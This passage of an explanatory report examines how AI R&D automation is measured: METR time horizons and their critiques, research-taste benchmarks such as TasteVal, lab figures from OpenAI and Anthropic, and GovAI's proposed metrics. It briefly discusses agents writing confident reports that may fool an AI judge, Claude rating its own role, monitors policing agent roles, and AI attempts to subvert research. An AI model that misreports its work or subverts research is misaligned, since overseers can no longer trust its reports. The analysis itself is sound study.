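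Other choices push the estimates down. METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but when someone gives up after ten hours, the task may well take longer than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) put the failed attempts back in, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler also tested what would happen if the timings were all off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another. Horizons then moved by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a reported 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

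Doubling times were much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. For example, if every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR thought, horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, and each is still twice the one before.

### Errors that grow with task length

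The slope is less reliable if the errors differ between short and long tasks. Witkin argues that they do in *Against the METR graph*, published by the AI news site Transformer. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, got about three successful timings per HCAST task, and paid people by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Witkin argues that most of them would have earned more by working slowly. Very short tasks leave little room for delay, but specialists might finish many of the long ones far sooner than the testers did. If so, the true range of task lengths is narrower than METR estimated, and horizons have grown more slowly than it reported.

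Suppose METR is right about one-hour tasks, but people with the right background would need only 5.4 hours for its 27-hour tasks. Growth over the past twenty months would then be 5.4-fold instead of 27-fold, and the doubling time would be about eight months instead of four, which would eliminate the recent speed-up. But the same error would lengthen the doubling time since 2019, when GPT-2 had a horizon of at most a few seconds, by less than a fifth.

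METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so METR expects errors that grow with length to have little effect on the long-run trend. But its note also includes a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks lack timings, so METR could be misjudging how much growth accelerated in 2025. The steady doubling times in the reanalysis don't fully answer Witkin either, because ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, which would work against Witkin's conclusion. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

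Witkin also doubts that the models' successes are genuine, because solutions to about a third of the HCAST tasks are public and models may have memorised them. When METR removed the public tasks from its 2026 set, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks, on which the model had done exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

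METR did not comment before Witkin's article appeared. In the discussion below it, one reader accepted much of the criticism of the human times but thought the exact values mattered less than the steady exponential growth. Another pointed to METR's follow-up work, which found similar exponential trends outside software. Witkin replied, also on Transformer, that those other measures share the same faults. He argued that annotators guessed many of the task lengths and that laboratories train their models hard for all of these measures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

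Witkin's conclusion that the graph "cannot be saved" goes further than the evidence. The criticisms show that any single horizon is a poor guide to what a model could replace, and they cast some doubt on the size of the recent speed-up. The growth itself would disappear only if long tasks were hundreds or thousands of times easier than METR thinks.

### Few long tasks and the shape of the curve

The best models are the hardest to measure, because METR's test set has few tasks that they sometimes fail. In late 2025 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The tasks added in January 2026 narrowed the interval, but its upper end was still more than twice the estimate. These intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. When ErnestScribbler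 included that uncertainty, the intervals became 14% wider. A METR researcher advises against reading anything into whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Because there are so few long tasks, results on very easy ones can shift the horizon in surprising ways. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so when a few occur, the fitted curve becomes shallower. A shallower curve also declines more slowly on long tasks, where there is little data to constrain it, and crosses 50% later. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon to over two hours.

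The logistic formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

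How people spent their time on these tasks may explain part of the flat stretch. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The recorded length of such a task is therefore a poor measure of how hard the work itself is.

Leading models crossed most of this flat range between GPT-4 (a horizon of about 4 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about an hour). Some of the rapid growth after 2023 may therefore have taken less improvement than the number of doublings suggests. By the same reasoning, each doubling beyond the flat range takes more improvement, so equally rapid growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be a stronger sign of acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

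*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the January 2026 data and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because there was no sign of a slowdown. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach a working month in the autumn of 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or in mid-2028 if it doubled every seven. These dates assume that a month-long task is a longer version of a day-long one, but METR points out that most month-long work involves other people, while every task in its set is self-contained.

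### Tidy tasks

The tasks also leave out much of what makes research engineering difficult. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a program scores every task, that no other agents take part, that few tasks limit resources or punish a single mistake, and that the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. They rated the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length. No model in the first study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

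In the original paper, success rates rose similarly on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. If that holds, tidy tasks overstate what models can do at a given time but not how fast they improve. But even the messier tasks could be scored by a program. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole, because passing the tests is only part of doing the job.

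Data from real work gives some reason to doubt that the trends also match there. Naam, whose comparison put extrapolated horizons far above those inside OpenAI and Google, also found that the gap was widening. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon in OpenAI's internal data grew much more slowly than the extrapolation predicted. Four months is a short period, and the extrapolated horizons come from a capability index, not METR's tasks. Still, Naam's comparison tests whether the trend holds in research more directly than a comparison between two halves of one benchmark does.

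### Faster doubling and AI's part in research

If the doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6, horizons on these tasks are growing about 1.9 times as fast as before. The calculation uses only task results and release dates, so it does not show what caused the acceleration. Bigger training runs, a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning, or AI that helps researchers find improvements sooner could each have produced it.

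The acceleration that Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which laboratories had deliberately targeted. This is weak evidence that the cause was a push on reinforcement learning rather than general help from AI with research, which might be expected to speed up progress on many kinds of work. AI may still have helped, since agents that write code could be especially useful for building the tasks and scorers that reinforcement learning needs.

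A longer horizon could still speed up future research by letting researchers delegate more, but the speed-up would grow more slowly than the horizon. Suppose a researcher has a 2-hour task and needs half an hour to instruct the agent and check its work. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. With the 8-hour horizon from the earlier example, the agent fails 23% of the time, so the task takes the researcher 0.5 + 0.23 × 2, or about 0.96 hours on average, a speed-up of 2.1. Doubling the horizon to 16 hours cuts the failure rate to 14% and raises the speed-up to about 2.6. An agent that never failed would raise it only to 4, because the researcher would still spend half an hour instructing and checking.

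METR argues that an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways and take more human work each time. Estimating how much a given time horizon speeds up research would require knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking output and doing the rest by hand. METR suggests getting this from the logs of programming tools or from recordings of researchers' screens.

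## Research judgment: choosing and reading experiments

Research judgment, which many sources call research taste, is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. The team that filtered near-identical files out of its training data needed all three skills. An agent without them could write correct code for the wrong experiment and waste a month of the team's chip time.

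Judgment matters more as coding gets easier. In the hypothetical laboratory, researchers prepared 40 experiments a week, but the chips could run only 20. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, the laboratory finds two improvements a week, however much code its agents write. If better choices raised the success rate to one in five, it would find four, the same gain as doubling the chips. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research taste in language models, treats taste as a multiplier on compute for this reason. It quotes the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, which predicted that hardware and waiting times would bring sharply diminishing returns unless the choice of experiments improved.

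### A fixed coder for every researcher

Most benchmarks of research work test judgment and coding together, so an agent with a good idea but a faulty program gets a low score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results, and the Researcher then designs the next experiment. One monitor rejects descriptions that contain code or leave research decisions to the Coder, and another rejects reports in which the Coder suggests what to try next.

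TasteVal has eight open-ended tasks, covering work such as curating training data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. The tasks are secret to prevent contamination, but Jaffe and Sherburn published the instructions for one they did not use. In that task, the Researcher gets about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million so that a small model trained on them predicts clean text as well as possible. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall, whichever comes first. The Researcher sees its score on one dataset, but its final result comes from a hidden one.

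The human baseline comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline. Twenty models released between 2023 and 2026 made six attempts at each task.

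The main score is a compute multiplier, applied here to experiment compute. It is the chip time the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the chip time the model needed. If the expert reached a final result in 40 hours and the model matched it in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model never matches the expert's final result, the comparison uses the model's own final result. For example, if the model takes 40 hours to reach a result the expert reached in 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

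Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that on average it needed less than half the best expert's chip time. The interval is wide because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so the average depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but comparing every model on the other seven gives almost the same figure. Three other models scored above 1 at their standard maximum settings, but their intervals include 1.

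Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder does not seem to have lowered the models' performance. When a single Opus 4.8 agent did both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked only as a Researcher.

More importantly, the 40 hours cover experiments and scoring but not the computation a model uses to think. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 1.29 at the maximum. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which at most $100 was for chip time, at $2.50 an hour. Some of the saving in experiment compute therefore came from using more computation for thinking. The trade is still worthwhile, since an average expert attempt cost $9,123 including salary, and it would be more so for experiments that need thousands of chips.

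### Two trends from the same runs

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of frontier models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% confidence interval: 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the same runs by their final results, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. By that measure, models improved at one steady rate, doubling every 14.6 months, with no statistically significant break.

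Both results can be correct because experiments have diminishing returns. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.5 after 5 hours of chip time, 0.7 after 10 hours and 1 after 40. Also suppose that three hypothetical models are released seven months apart, and each uses its full 40 hours.

| Model's release | Final score | Expert's time to the same score | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.5 | 5 hours | 0.125 |
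| Month 7 | 0.7 | 10 hours | 0.25 |
| Month 14 | 1.0 | 40 hours | 1 |

The final score rises steadily, by a factor of about 1.4 each time. The multiplier first doubles and then quadruples, so its doubling time falls from seven months to three and a half. The multiplier grew faster because the models reached the flat part of the expert's curve, where a modest improvement in score takes the expert many hours of experiments.

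The published results follow the same pattern. Between the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the multiplier rose about ninefold, from 0.03 to 0.28, and the final score rose about threefold, from 0.22 to 0.70. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, less than a year later, the multiplier rose another eightfold, but the final score rose only 1.6-fold, to 1.14.

Which trend matters more depends on how a laboratory uses the time it saves. If it wants to raise one score that is hard to improve, reaching the old score sooner helps only a little, and the final score is the better guide. If it has many new problems to work on, it can stop each project earlier and start the next, so halving the time per result could nearly double its output. Real laboratories probably do some of both.

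The steady trend in final scores is also weaker evidence against acceleration than it looks, because most of the tasks have a theoretical best score and gains would slow as models approached it. The most likely date for a break in the final scores was again the release of GPT-5.2, but a break that strong would appear by chance about 12% of the time. The evidence for a break in the multiplier is much stronger. That break still appeared when Jaffe and Sherburn compared every model directly with the experts, and it appeared in most resamples even without the two newest models.

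Experiment compute is only one input to AI progress, so a doubling every three months does not mean that progress doubles at that rate. The tasks also run one experiment at a time. A multiplier of 2 means the same result in half the time on the same chip, and that speedup may not carry over to a laboratory that runs hundreds of experiments at once.

### When the metric comes with the problem

TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem and a score to improve, so it could be measuring skill at optimising a given number. Researchers at frontier laboratories often have to work out what to measure. To test the effect of this difference, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that withheld the scoring method and the data for checking progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

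With only four tasks, neither multiplier's fall is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had the metric. Still, the best guess is that a ready-made metric accounts for about half of the models' measured efficiency. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the final score poorly. The two multipliers fell by similar proportions, so there is no sign that the trend depends on having a metric, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

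Models were worse than the experts at distinguishing real improvements from noise. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, yet it had a multiplier of 1.72. Mistaking luck for progress probably does little harm in TasteVal, where scoring has low noise and usually takes under ten minutes. A laboratory that makes the same mistake could waste a month of training compute because of one misleading result.

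The models also relied on known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 final submissions by novelty, and none contained a structural component absent from the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and 72% of them combined published methods. A limit of forty hours on one chip may favor combining known methods, in which case the test cannot show whether models are less inventive than people.

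### Choosing what to study

TasteVal does not test how well models choose research problems. No quick experiment can score that choice, so tests of this skill compare models' choices with what experts prefer or what researchers later publish. METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations suggests that they may be weaker where feedback is slow.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how often models agree with expert preferences between research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a researcher clearly preferred one proposal to the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models were close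 to the 50% expected from guessing.

The 77% figure comes from unusually clear cases. Before any discussion, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement was 68% among the revised judgments in which a researcher was strongly confident, and it rose further when only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points were kept. A single expert's opinion is therefore a poor standard for evaluating human or AI judgments of an ordinary pair of proposals.

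A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that people beat chance only after a discussion, which the models never had. The person who replied agreed but argued that varying a model's reasoning effort was a more principled test. Fable 5 improved from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. Longer reasoning may not substitute for discussion with a colleague, however, because 17% of the researchers' disagreements arose from one of them misreading the proposal.

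Some of Fable 5's errors also have little to do with judging research. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 agreed with the experts 69% of the time on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions.

Agreement with experts is a fair test of whether a model could stand in for a researcher who reviews proposals, which is the use Baig and colleagues have in mind. It can't show that a model judges better than the experts. Nearly a quarter of the disagreements came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise. A model that predicted those outcomes more accurately than the experts would score lower for disagreeing with them.

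*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written research proposals with papers that people published in 2026, instead of relying on expert opinion. Agents based on six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The study used the similarity among the 2026 papers as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. The six models did not include the strongest of 2026, so leading models might do better.

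Proposals matched human papers much more often on the problem than on the approach. For example, one 2026 paper addresses the time some language models lose fetching specialised parts of themselves from slow memory. It trains the model to reuse parts it has fetched recently. An AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts the model would need next. IdeaTaste counts this as a different approach, but nobody has shown that it would work less well. Human papers rarely share an approach with each other either. The human researchers could also build on work from early 2026 that the agents could not search.

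Zhong and colleagues tested whether AI proposals with no human counterpart were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers without being told their source. On a 100-point scale for expected success, the unmatched proposals scored 26 points lower than comparable papers, while proposals with a human counterpart scored 15 points lower. This suggests that the unmatched ideas were weaker, but reviewers correctly identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have lowered the proposals' ratings.

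The ratings agree less well with the benchmark when individual models are compared. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched among the fewest and received the highest. How often a model's proposals resemble future papers therefore seems a poor way to rank models, even if a proposal that resembles one is somewhat more likely to be good.

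Citations are another possible standard. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and measures impact by a paper's expected total citations. That standard rewards influence instead of resemblance, but citations take years to accumulate and exclude work that companies don't publish.

The most direct test of a model's research judgment is to carry out competing ideas and compare the results. Zhong and colleagues cite experiments in which models' ideas had an advantage over human ideas, but the advantage narrowed once people carried the ideas out. At $282 an attempt, agents could test many small ideas this way. A laboratory can rarely afford to try two directions for its next large model, so a model's judgment is hardest to check on the most expensive research decisions.

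## What laboratories count: agent use, code, experiments and delegated tasks

Tests of research judgment measure what models can do under controlled conditions. Laboratories learn what AI does at work from their own records of how long agents run, how many experiments researchers start and how often agents finish the tasks people give them. OpenAI published such figures in September and November 2026, and Anthropic published its own in September.

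### Inputs, activity and results

Inputs are what a laboratory uses for research, such as chips, staff time and agent time. Activity is what people and agents do with those inputs, and results are what the laboratory gains from the activity. For the team that filtered near-identical files out of its training data, the agent's running time was an input, the filter's code and the two training runs were activity, and the finding that the filter helped was a result.

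| Quantity | Type | What could raise it without any gain in research |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time | Input | Slower agents, or several agents repeating the same work |
| Spending on agents | Input | A switch to more expensive models |
| Code written | Activity | Longer programs, or fixes for faulty code |
| Experiments run | Activity | More chips, or smaller experiments |
| Share of work that AI leads | Activity | A more generous rating of the same work |
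| Success on delegated tasks | Result | Easier tasks, or a lenient judge |
| Improvements adopted in the next model | Result | Counting one improvement as several |

OpenAI's November report uses a similar division but lists lines of code and experiments as outputs. Both can increase without the laboratory learning anything, so they fit better under activity.

Measures of input, such as tokens used, are the easiest to inflate. In April, Meta introduced a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which tracks how many tokens each team's AI tools consume. A team could move up the leaderboard by having agents reread the same files repeatedly. Another problem, according to The Next Web, is that some companies reporting growth in agent use also sell the agents.

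### Agent use at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent running around the clock adds three a day. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. By October, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

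An hour of agent time doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of human work. An agent may write in a minute what would take a person an hour, or it may spend eight hours monitoring a training run in which nothing goes wrong. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much running time produces 3.1 times as much science.

OpenAI also put a dollar value on the computation its agents used. For the median researcher, it was more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. The 90th percentile was above $7,000 a day in August, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a top figure of $23,000 a day in November. These amounts use the list prices that outside customers pay, so a switch to a more expensive model raises them even if agents do the same work. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation,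 including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

Median spending roughly quadrupled in two months, while average running time less than doubled. A few heavy users can raise an average but have little effect on a median, so the difference may mean that agents spread from enthusiasts to ordinary staff. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a few people at OpenAI seemed comfortable with many agents, while most used them sparingly. By October, more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Higher prices per token could also explain some of the rise in spending.

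### Experiments, support requests and software releases

In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly.

By August, agents had enabled researchers at the hypothetical laboratory to prepare 40 experiments a week, but its chips could run only 20. If the laboratory then doubled its chips, it would run 40. That increase would require both the agents and the chips, so the number of experiments can't be used to determine how much each contributed. Experiments per unit of compute would be a better measure, provided that the laboratory also reported their size, since researchers can run more experiments by making each one smaller.

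OpenAI found signs that its researchers ask colleagues for help less often. Posts in one of its main technical support channels declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. This measure is harder to inflate than token use because nobody gets credit for asking fewer questions. The decline suggests that agents now solve problems that used to take up a colleague's time, although some of their answers may be wrong.

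Activity can also grow much faster than results. Suppose developers at a software company start using agents and write three times as much code, but release only 1.5 times as many programs. Each release now takes twice as much code. The extra code may make the programs better, but a large gain in quality is less likely if customers do not download them more often.

Someone still has to review, test and combine the code before a release. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more. In AI research, the equivalents of releases and downloads are findings a laboratory trusts and improvements it puts into its next model. A laboratory that counts only code and experiments would not notice if these grew more slowly than the counts.

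### How often agents finish the job

A success rate is more informative than a count of activity, which includes failed work. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify researchers' sessions by whether the task succeeded and how long it would have taken a person. Between January and July, the success rate generally rose for tasks of several lengths. Over the last six months, however, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

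The November report gives the share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention. OpenAI estimates that this share rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The September report counts tasks on which people helped as successes, so the two reports' figures aren't directly comparable. An intervention can be anything from a one-line correction to an hour of debugging, so the number of interventions doesn't show how much time people spent.

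#### The AI judge

An AI judge may pass a failed task because the agent's report sounds confident, and newer agents may write more convincing reports. Suppose agents really succeeded on 23% of tasks in both March and October, and the judge made no mistakes in March. To produce a 46% success rate in October, the judge would have to pass about 30% of the failures, since 0.23 + 0.30 × 0.77 ≈ 0.46. Researchers who checked a sample of sessions would probably notice so many errors. A lenient judge could explain part of the rise but is unlikely to explain all of it.

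The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, the classifier can judge 50 of them, and 30 of those succeed. The reported success rate is 60%, but the true rate would be 40% if 10 of the other 50 succeeded and 70% if 40 did. This omission probably matters most for research that depends on judgment, because a session log often shows whether a program passed its tests but seldom whether an interpretation of an experiment was right.

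#### The choice of what to delegate

Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed between March and October. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from a tenth of the tasks to half, overall success would rise from about 30% to 52% without the agents getting better at either.

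Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where monitoring was among the categories of agent work that grew most noticeably between January and August. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove the problem, because three hours of watching a training run counts the same as three hours of difficult programming. But the change in mix could also have hidden some improvement, since researchers also began to delegate more high-level work. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving its current agents a fixed sample of March's tasks, or by weighting October's success rates by March's mix of tasks.

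The November interviews come closer to measuring research results. Researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said Codex had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also criticised agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". The sample of ideas is too small to estimate AI's share reliably, but a continuing record of who or what first proposed each adopted improvement could be more useful than another count of code.

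### Levels of automation at Anthropic

OpenAI's success rates leave out work that researchers did not delegate to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a broader measure, the share of all the company's AI R&D that AI performs. The company uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, people and AI collaborate. At level 4, AI leads, completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, AI works without people.

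*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level.

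Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. The index weights tasks by human working time, so a week-long task counts for more than an hour-long one.

*Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) gives an example of level 4. After a data pipeline fails overnight, an engineer gives Claude the error report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, and writes and tests a repair. It then reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. The engineer still decides whether to deploy the repair.

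The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. If a quarter of the work was just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could raise all of it to that level within months. Slightly more generous ratings could have the same effect, and Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary between collaborating and leading is subjective. This possibility is harder to dismiss because Claude rates its own role. An outside team could check the index by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

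Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% do not show which company has automated more. If researchers at a third company delegated a tenth of their work and agents completed 90% of that tenth, the company would report a much higher success rate than OpenAI, but AI would lead only about 9% of its research. A higher level of automation also doesn't always save time, since supervising a repair may take a person as long as making it.

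### People, chips and permissions

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues at GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, proposed 14 metrics for AI R&D automation and its effects. The metrics include benchmarks, trials and staff surveys, as well as measures of how a company organises its people, chips and rules.

Time-tracking software could record how researchers divide their day, possibly with an AI model that sorts what is on the screen into categories. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to instructing agents and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss work done away from the computer, such as solving a problem on a walk, and a change in company priorities could be mistaken for automation.

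Headcount is easier to collect but harder to interpret. A company may need fewer researchers if agents do much of the work. Until automation is complete, though, agents can make each remaining researcher more valuable, so the company may hire more. Chan and colleagues would also track how much performance varies between researchers, because a widening gap could mean that some get far more out of AI than others. Salaries and compute budgets could be used to estimate performance, but they are poor measures for research that takes years to show results.

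The distribution of compute shows how many chips go to training, experiments, customers and the company's own agents. If the agents and customers both use twice as much compute, the company may simply have grown. Automation is a more likely explanation if the agents' use quadruples while customers' use doubles.

Compute can also shift for unrelated reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. Viewed alone, the breakdown by model could make the security restriction look like a change in research strategy.

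Permission lists set out whether agents need human approval for actions such as changing production code or starting a training run. Looser rules suggest that agents do more on their own and that people need to oversee them more carefully. But practice can differ from the list if managers grant exceptions easily or approve requests without reading them.

#### When capital share misleads

Capital share is the percentage of R&D spending that goes to compute:

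capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

A laboratory's capital share, the fraction of its spending that goes to compute, should rise as AI takes over human work and spending moves from salaries to chips. Suppose a laboratory spends $600 million a year on compute, $300 million on staff and $100 million on everything else, so its capital share is 60%. If it adds a $1 billion training run the next year and changes nothing else, its capital share rises to 80% ($1.6 billion of $2 billion), although people still do every task they did before.

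The measure can also miss automation. Suppose the laboratory skips the large training run and has agents take over half of its coding, which costs $60 million in compute. In the same year, the price of chips falls by a tenth, so the laboratory's other compute costs $540 million instead of $600 million. Total compute spending stays at $600 million and the capital share stays at 60%, even though agents do far more of the work.

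The laboratory could avoid both mistakes by reporting how much it spends on its own agents. That amount would stay the same in the year of the large training run and rise by $60 million in the year when agents took over coding. For this reason, Chan and colleagues suggest combining capital share with data on how the company allocates its compute.

### Who should report what

Companies would have to collect most of this information, but Chan and colleagues do not think companies should publish all of it. They rated how feasible and sensitive each measure is, and suggested who should act on it.

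| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Suggested role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Companies track it; outside groups build the software |
| Headcount | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies track it; outside groups estimate it from public sources |
| Distribution of compute | Moderate to high | High | Companies track it and report it to governments in confidence; outside groups estimate it |
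| Capital share | High | Moderate | Companies track it and report it to governments in confidence |
| AI permissions | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Companies track them |

The distribution of compute is sensitive because competitors could learn from it how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them. Anthropic has nevertheless published a small part of this information, reporting that about 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety research in one week of July. The company adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the percentage does not directly measure effort.

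Chan and colleagues also consider confidential reporting suitable for how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, and for incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research. Details of such incidents could expose security weaknesses. Governments could publish industry totals instead of figures for each company. But there are only a handful of frontier companies, so each could subtract its own figure from the total and get a fair idea of what its rivals had reported.

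Figures reported confidentially may still be inaccurate. A company might understate automation to avoid regulation, or overstate it to attract customers and investors. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations collect some of the data under a common protocol, particularly for staff surveys. Anthropic plans to go further by placing evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

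## How much faster AI makes researchers

Labour uplift is how much more researchers get done with AI than without it. With an uplift of 2, a researcher does in one month what would have taken two months without AI. A laboratory's records of agent use and delegated tasks are not enough to determine its uplift.

Kwa calls this serial uplift, because AI is then as useful as making every researcher do everything, including reading and meetings, that many times faster. Parallel uplift instead compares AI with hiring that many times as many researchers. Cotra describes a serial uplift of 10 as a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten times as many people would achieve less, since they would have to divide up the work and keep one another informed.

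### One speed-up, several answers

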